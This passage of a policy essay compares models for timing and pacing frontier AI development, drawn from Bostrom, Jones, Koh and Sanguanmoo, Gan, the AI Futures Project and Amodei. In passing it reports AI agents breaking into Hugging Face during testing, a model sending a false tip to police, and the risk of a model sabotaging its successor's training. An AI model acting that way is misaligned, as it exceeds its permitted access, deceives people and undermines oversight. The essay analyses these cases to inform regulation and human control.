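Waiting is nearly pointless if progress in reducing the risk is very slow, as it is for a forest owner who learns nothing, and a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast. Other assumptions change the best delay moderately. With a 50 percent risk now and 10 percent of it removed each year, discounting the future at 3 percent a year lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after AI is also twice as good, the delay falls to 6.7 years, and allowing for diminishing returns to extra years of life then raises it to 8.4.

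Bostrom's equations imply a simple rule. People should launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate afterwards and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year, people should launch when the remaining risk of extinction is about 19 percent.

This figure depends on the annual death rate m₀, which Bostrom sets at 2.5 percent to give a life expectancy of 40 years. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year, so the model overstates the deaths from a short delay about threefold. At 0.8 percent, people should wait until the risk is about 6 percent. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so for longer delays the right figure is between 6 and 19 percent. The eight-month delay in the table would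 become several years.

A more elaborate version of the model assumes that safety research advances fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then study the system itself. The best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This form of staged commitment requires a system that researchers can study safely before its release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, so some of the danger may come before the pause begins.

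Bostrom also models safety tests that the system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. The developer should then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than choose a date in advance. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

### Higher incomes and longer lives

The people in Bostrom's model accept large risks mainly because they hope to live much longer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks what risk would be acceptable if AI mainly made people richer. The answer depends on γ, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer.

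In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. An American's year of life is worth about six years of consumption today, and that figure rises with income. Society should stop using AI once the figure reaches ten, because a 1 percent chance of losing ten years' consumption then cancels a 10 percent gain. If γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 1, society should stop after 40 years, with consumption up 55-fold and a total extinction risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, society should not start using AI for any γ of 1 or more.

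In a second model, the risk of extinction arises only once, at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth, same lifespan | Unlimited consumption at once, same lifespan | 10% growth, lifespan doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

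When γ is above 1, the value of a year of life has an upper limit, however much a person consumes, so even unlimited wealth is worth only a small risk of extinction. In the model, the value of longer lives has no such limit, because an extra year of life is the same kind of good as the years extinction would take away.

Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces it from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if they double. The increase occurs because all later generations would live longer too, so it depends on how much one values adding years to the lives of people who don't yet exist.

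Jones notes that the models treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk than the table suggests. It may also be best to delay AI while the risk can still be reduced.

### Who agrees to the gamble

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery, which normally requires the patient's consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent, and says that launching should require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that Bostrom's calculation reflects what people want. He expects that the average person would reject the question, rather than answer 20 percent or even 1 percent, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000.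 Both this prediction and the assumption that people would simply maximise their expected years of life are guesses.

People who would die during a delay have not agreed to it either. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, so younger and healthier voters could outvote those with the least time left. Häggström could answer that a launch creates a new danger for everyone, while a delay leaves an existing one in place. A vote would at least let both groups argue their case, whereas at present the companies decide.

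Bostrom treats the launch as a single gamble, as does Jones's second model. Häggström warns that someone who accepts a 2 percent risk for one AI model may find the same figure applied to each later model and to every competitor's models, so the total risk would keep growing.

### Three kinds of loss from delay

People can make up for some losses from delay later. If an accounting tool arrives a year late, its users lose a year of benefits and then have the tool, much as the forest owner gives up $15 million by waiting. Jones estimates that Americans would value avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at more than a year's GDP per person. By that estimate, a delay that cost a tenth of a year's GDP would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by about a tenth of a percentage point.

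Delay is irreversible for people who die but would have lived if AI had arrived sooner. Everyone else can still change course, and the deaths accumulate gradually. Even if AI could prevent every death from its first day, a one-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.8 percent of the people now alive. Counting only lives, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. The real threshold is probably lower, because new medicines have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients, as Bostrom acknowledges. But if safety research is achieving nothing, even a few avoidable deaths are a reason not to wait.

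The balance shifts further towards waiting if future generations count, since extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a short delay would not. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on this view, even a very long delay could in theory be best if it reduced the risk of extinction.

A delay could also end the opportunity for good if a pause became a permanent ban or another disaster struck first. Delay would then risk irreversible loss too, so the irreversibility effect would no longer automatically favour it. If a successful launch is worth 1, extinction 0 and continued life without superintelligence h, the highest risk worth taking in a choice between now and never is 1 − h. Bostrom's lifespans imply that h is 40/1,400, or about 0.03. Jones's figures for γ = 2 and 10 percent growth imply an h of 0.95 if AI only makes people richer, and 0.71 if it also doubles their lifespans.

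Suppose a launch today has a 20 percent risk of extinction, and a pause would reduce this to 10 percent but has a probability z of becoming permanent. Leaving aside deaths during the pause, waiting is better if

(1 − z) × 0.9 + z × h > 0.8.

If h is 0.03, the pause is worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 11 percent. If h is 0.71, the limit is about 53 percent. If h is 0.95, even a permanent ban is better than launching at either level of risk. People who agree about the dangers of AI can therefore disagree about a pause because they disagree about how much humanity would lose without superintelligence.

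Bostrom describes how a permanent ban could arise without anyone intending it, because each group of decision-makers might prefer to wait a little longer. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single dominant power or an international body controlled the timing. Laws can also be repealed, so a ban would have to be unusually well enforced to last forever.

Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause when it mattered. Work could move to secret programmes, the military or less careful countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance in a sudden leap when the pause ended. Developers could then resume work but not return to the small steps they might have taken before, and the leap could carry them past a warning interval.

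The risks of a pause depend on who pauses. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up, though for the same reason it may last only a few months. A tightly enforced global ban could last long enough for slow safety research to succeed, but it would also be the hardest kind of pause to end, because development could not continue in any country.

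## Rules for advancing AI by stages

Rules that let AI advance in steps, with each step depending on evidence, fall between a short pause by one company and a global ban. Such a rule would have to limit the harm a step can do, leave time to learn from it, ensure that someone can and will stop, and keep rivals from capturing the gains in the meantime. The proposals of 2024 to 2026 each address some of these conditions and assume the others are met.

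### Learning by waiting or by using

How fast to start adopting a technology depends on how people learn about its dangers. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assumed that people learn about the dangers as time passes, whatever they do with the technology. Joshua Gans (2025) assumed that they learn only by adopting it. According to Gan's (2026) summary in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, adoption should be gradual if society learns over time, while learning from adoption generally favours going faster.

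For example, suppose a new technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe. When everyone uses it, it is worth 1 a year to society if it is safe and −3 if it is dangerous. If it is dangerous, people who have started using it cannot stop. Society decides what share of people may start in the first year. It lets everyone else start in the second year unless it has learned that the technology is dangerous. The table gives the expected value over the two years.

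| Share of people who start in the first year | Society knows the answer by the second year | Chance of knowing equals the share who started |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| One third | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Two thirds | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Everyone | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Nobody should adopt the technology early if time alone will show whether it is dangerous, because early users would be stuck with it if it were. But if people can find out only by using it, two thirds of potential users should start at once, because society would learn nothing by waiting.

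Learning through use makes sense only if the possible loss is limited. If the dangerous version caused losses of 30 a year instead of 3, nobody should start early in either column. A society that could learn only from use would then never find out whether the technology was safe.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

People learn about frontier AI in both ways, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines them in one model. In each period, a firm chooses the scale of a technology, meaning how far to develop or deploy it. The scale can rise or stay the same, but never fall. What people know depends on the scale reached and the time elapsed, and the two may interact. For instance, a side effect of large-scale use may become visible only after several years.

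The technology is either beneficial or harmful. A larger scale increases society's gain in each period if the technology is beneficial, and its loss if the technology is harmful. The firm may ignore part of the harm or keep an unusually large part of the gains, so with the same information it is at least as eager to expand as society is. The firm may also know more than the regulator.

An adaptive speed limit caps the scale of the technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only what it knows at the time. The cap can rise faster after good news and stay still after bad news, but it never forces the firm to reduce its scale. Below the cap, the firm faces no tax or other restriction.

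Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this cap gives society the best possible guarantee, whatever the firm might know and however much it ignores the harm. In the example above, suppose the regulator will learn the answer by the second year and the firm counts only a third of any loss. Without regulation, the firm expects to gain 0.6 a year, so it lets everyone start at once, and society gets 0.4. With a cap of zero in the first year, society gets 0.8. Any private test results the firm has cannot reduce that figure, because if they look bad enough for a firm that undercounts harm to hold back, holding back is also best for society.

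Taxes offer no such guarantee. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), examined rules such as a tax proportional to the amount of development. In the worst case under such a tax, the firm hears no bad news, grows gradually more optimistic and keeps going, and society's loss has no limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo expect this pattern with technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, because the absence of disasters makes people think the technology is safe. A fixed quota stops the firm however optimistic it has become. They compare the quota to a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test new products within set limits. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had adopted sandboxes for financial technology.

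Their second theorem concerns whether a regulator will stick to the rule it announces. Firms that expect the regulator to replace the rule later will act accordingly. If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, then of the rules with the same guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit would never give the regulator a reason to abandon it. This is attractive for AI because developers have rewritten their own stopping rules as their models approached the thresholds. But the theorem assumes a regulator who wants what is best for society, and a regulator under pressure from companies might still give way.

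The speed limit therefore helps with two of the conditions, by leaving time for information to arrive and by moving the decision to stop from the firm to the regulator. The model does not include a rival who might take the opportunity, and it treats losses mildly. A harmful technology does damage in every period, but no scale ends the process, so the regulator can always stop raising the cap in the next period. That assumption suits fraud or pollution better than loss of control over AI.

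The assumption that the scale never falls fits models with public weights better than models a developer can withdraw, as OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider a version in which people can make a harmful technology safe by developing protections against it, though no faster at larger scales than at smaller ones. Waiting then gives people time to develop protections as well as to gain information.

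### A risk ceiling and a deadline

In Gan's model of risk ceilings, a catastrophe ends the process. The model covers the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A developer divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. Safety research reduces the state hazard and the step hazard of every later model.

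A regulator wants to promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline. Under the ceiling, the monthly hazard of catastrophe never exceeds 4.9 percent for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. This is somewhat looser than the 1 percent per company that the AI Futures Project has used as an example. The deadline requires every level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months late, because a rival might catch up by then.

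Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan uses a reference value at which a month of research, with 5 percent of the developer's computing power, removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Let a be the true productivity as a multiple of this value. If researchers learned nothing, the last model of the period would have a hazard about 57 times the ceiling. Even if the developer put all its computing power into safety research, reducing the hazard that far would take

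17.2 / a months.

Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows another 12, for a total of 30 months. If a is below 0.57, no rule can meet both guarantees.

Gan then constructs a rule that keeps both promises if a is at least 0.69. For 12 months the developer puts all its computing power into safety research, and capability does not advance. It then follows its original development path, with every model arriving exactly 12 months late. Computing power doubles every six months, so after a year the same capability research needs only 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50 percent, leaving 87.5 percent for safety research.

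If a is 0.69, this rule leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Customers receive no services for 30 months, but over five years they lose only 13 percent of the value of the services, because most of that value comes later, when there is much more computing power.

| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out | What the developer does | Chance of catastrophe at that productivity | Services lost over five years |
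|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No rule keeps both promises | – | – |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Learns for 12 months, then repeats the path with all spare computing power on safety | 8% | 13% |
| 1 | Learns for 7.5 months, then repeats the path with 40% of computing power on safety | 8% | 4.1% |

With better evidence about how productive safety research is, a regulator could keep the promises at a much smaller loss to customers. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the reference value, the necessary loss would be less than a third as large as if it could rule out only values below 0.69.

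Learning first is best in this scenario because what researchers learn from early models also makes later ones safer. If half of that knowledge became useless as models advanced, and safety research on the strongest models were three times as productive, the best time to begin a 12-month pause would move from the start to about month 9. Bostrom's advice to advance quickly and pause near the end is more plausible under those assumptions. But three quarters of the danger in the scenario falls in the last three months, and a pause that begins after about month 16 generally adds more risk than it removes, because the developer would spend it with a model that is already dangerous.

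All of these figures rest on judgment, not measurement. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent, the 12-month lead, and an estimate that regulation could reduce the risk to 40 percent, from which Gan calculated the reference productivity. Others put the risk much lower, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting risk does not change the 0.57 and 0.69 limits if the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion. An error in the productivity estimate matters more, because the regulator would have to give up one of its promises if safety research were half as productive as Gan's reference value.

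A risk ceiling caps the probability of an irreversible AI catastrophe because no rule can cap its size. This is the closest these models come to a bounded loss. The deadline is meant to preserve the opportunity, and the first year of safety research provides knowledge in time. Gan simply assumes that the developer follows these rules.

### Four ways to slow a developer

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. About a week later, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which lists four options and calls them tentative.

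The simplest rule is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers. Inspectors could check this with little preparation, so the pause would be easy to enforce. But it is a stopgap, and it leaves no computing power for safety research.

Under another option, companies would have to devote at least 70 percent of their computing power to customers and 25 percent to safety research. Outsiders cannot easily tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the results and most of the code. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would therefore be sharing it with its competitors. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it once the publication rules worked.

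A government could instead require companies to use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The public would then usually have a new model before the company used it to build the next one, so outsiders would have time to find its faults. The rule would also delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage the training of its successor.

The fourth option is to cap each company's risk of irreversible failure at a level such as 1 percent a month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would enforce the cap. They would estimate the risk for a coming period, since nobody can measure an irreversible failure afterwards.

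Gan compared versions of these rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works, adjusting each rule to use about a year of delay.

| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Pause, with the freed computing power spent on safety research | 21 to 68 lower |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 15 to 71 lower |
| Only older models for AI research | From 12 higher to 36 lower |
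| Monthly risk ceiling | From 24 higher to 74 lower |

The pause and the minimum shares reduce risk more reliably because they move computing power into safety research early. The ceiling and the rule about older models slow development mainly near the end, when the developer's current model is already dangerous. If safety research had no effect, the minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points and the rule about older models by about 17, because a slower developer spends more time with dangerous models.

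Minimum shares fix the pace of development but let the danger vary with the productivity of safety research, whereas a ceiling limits the danger but lets the delay vary with that productivity. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling would delay development by 25 months if safety research were half as productive as in the reference case, and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. No country with a rival a year behind could accept such delays.

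A monthly ceiling also allows more total risk the longer development takes. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk of causing a catastrophe every month, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 42 percent over 18 months and 60 percent over 30 months. Gan suggests that a limit on total hazard would control the probability of catastrophe directly. The AI Futures Project regards even 1 percent a month as enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

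The AI Futures Project nevertheless thinks a ceiling would be the best of the four if assessors could apply it well. A ceiling rewards a company for using safer methods, while a fixed share only slows it down. If a company caught one of its models trying to influence the training of the next, it could lower its estimated risk by withdrawing that model. But the assessors would have to put a number on something nobody has observed, and companies would press them to keep it low. A government could also use such a flexible judgement to punish a company it disliked.

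The AI Futures Project relies on the American lead to keep the opportunity open. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development halted, because Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models. If China came close, the United States could speed up again. Some safety work need not reduce the lead. When Gan moved computing power from customers to safety and left capability research unchanged, no model was delayed. Reducing services to customers by 11.5 percent over the period lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent.

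### Evaluators and waiting periods

Amodei's plan of September 2026 has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have, to check its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

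Embedded evaluators mainly improve information. An evaluator with access to every team at OpenAI might have connected the warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in. Reporting a danger may not prevent it, though, unless someone has a duty to act on the report. The other two steps protect the opportunity, because a developer that slows down along with its rivals loses no ground to them. Evaluators could also help each company learn sooner that a rival has stopped, which matters for restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

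Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training runs and releases. That power would address the main weakness of developers' own rules, which leave the decision to stop only to people who profit from continuing.

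The waiting period is meant to let developers learn more before the next commitment, so it should be at least as long as they take to find faults. Anthropic needed about two months to discover that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police, so a 60-day wait would barely have been enough. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which could become longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Such a wait restricts only the use of a model in building its successors, so it would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

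Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares frontier development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver should stop the car. Häggström supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate self-improving AI from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks. Six of 60 days would add about a year, roughly the delay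 the AI Futures Project thinks the United States can accept, and six of 90 days would add a year and a half. These are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

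### Who should set the pace

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Sacks argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs that large developers can absorb and small ones cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40 percent. Sacks also thinks such rules would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use.

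Lawmakers could reduce the cost problem by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models. Those rules would not cover smaller models that anyone can download and alter, which also worry safety advocates, as VandeHei and Allen note. The race model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests that having fewer competitors might not be entirely bad for safety.

Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on official approval, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). He told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic", and he holds developers responsible for safety (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Liability is a reasonable answer to harms a developer can pay for, but not to larger or irreversible ones.

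Critics who favour regulation also have doubts about Amodei's role. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position may sincerely want everyone to slow down and also benefit if a slowdown preserves its lead.

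Koh and Sanguanmoo's model gives some support to Karpf's worry. The cap protects society because a regulator sets it using its own information, without relying on the firm's account. But frontier AI companies hold most of the relevant information. To set such a cap, a government would need embedded evaluators who answered to it, or its own staff who could interpret the evaluators' findings.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, comes closest to an adaptive speed limit. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026) dismisses this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The cap in Koh and Sanguanmoo's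 model also rises, but it protects society because it can stop rising for as long as necessary after bad news. Whether OpenAI's limits would do the same depends on who judges the safeguards and whether that judge can refuse to let developers proceed.

So far no such judge has legal power over the American developers' pace. The leading companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on 29 September, promising to police themselves. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law. Amodei now thinks that only a law can make every company comply, and a company that slows down before one passes has to bet that its rivals will follow.
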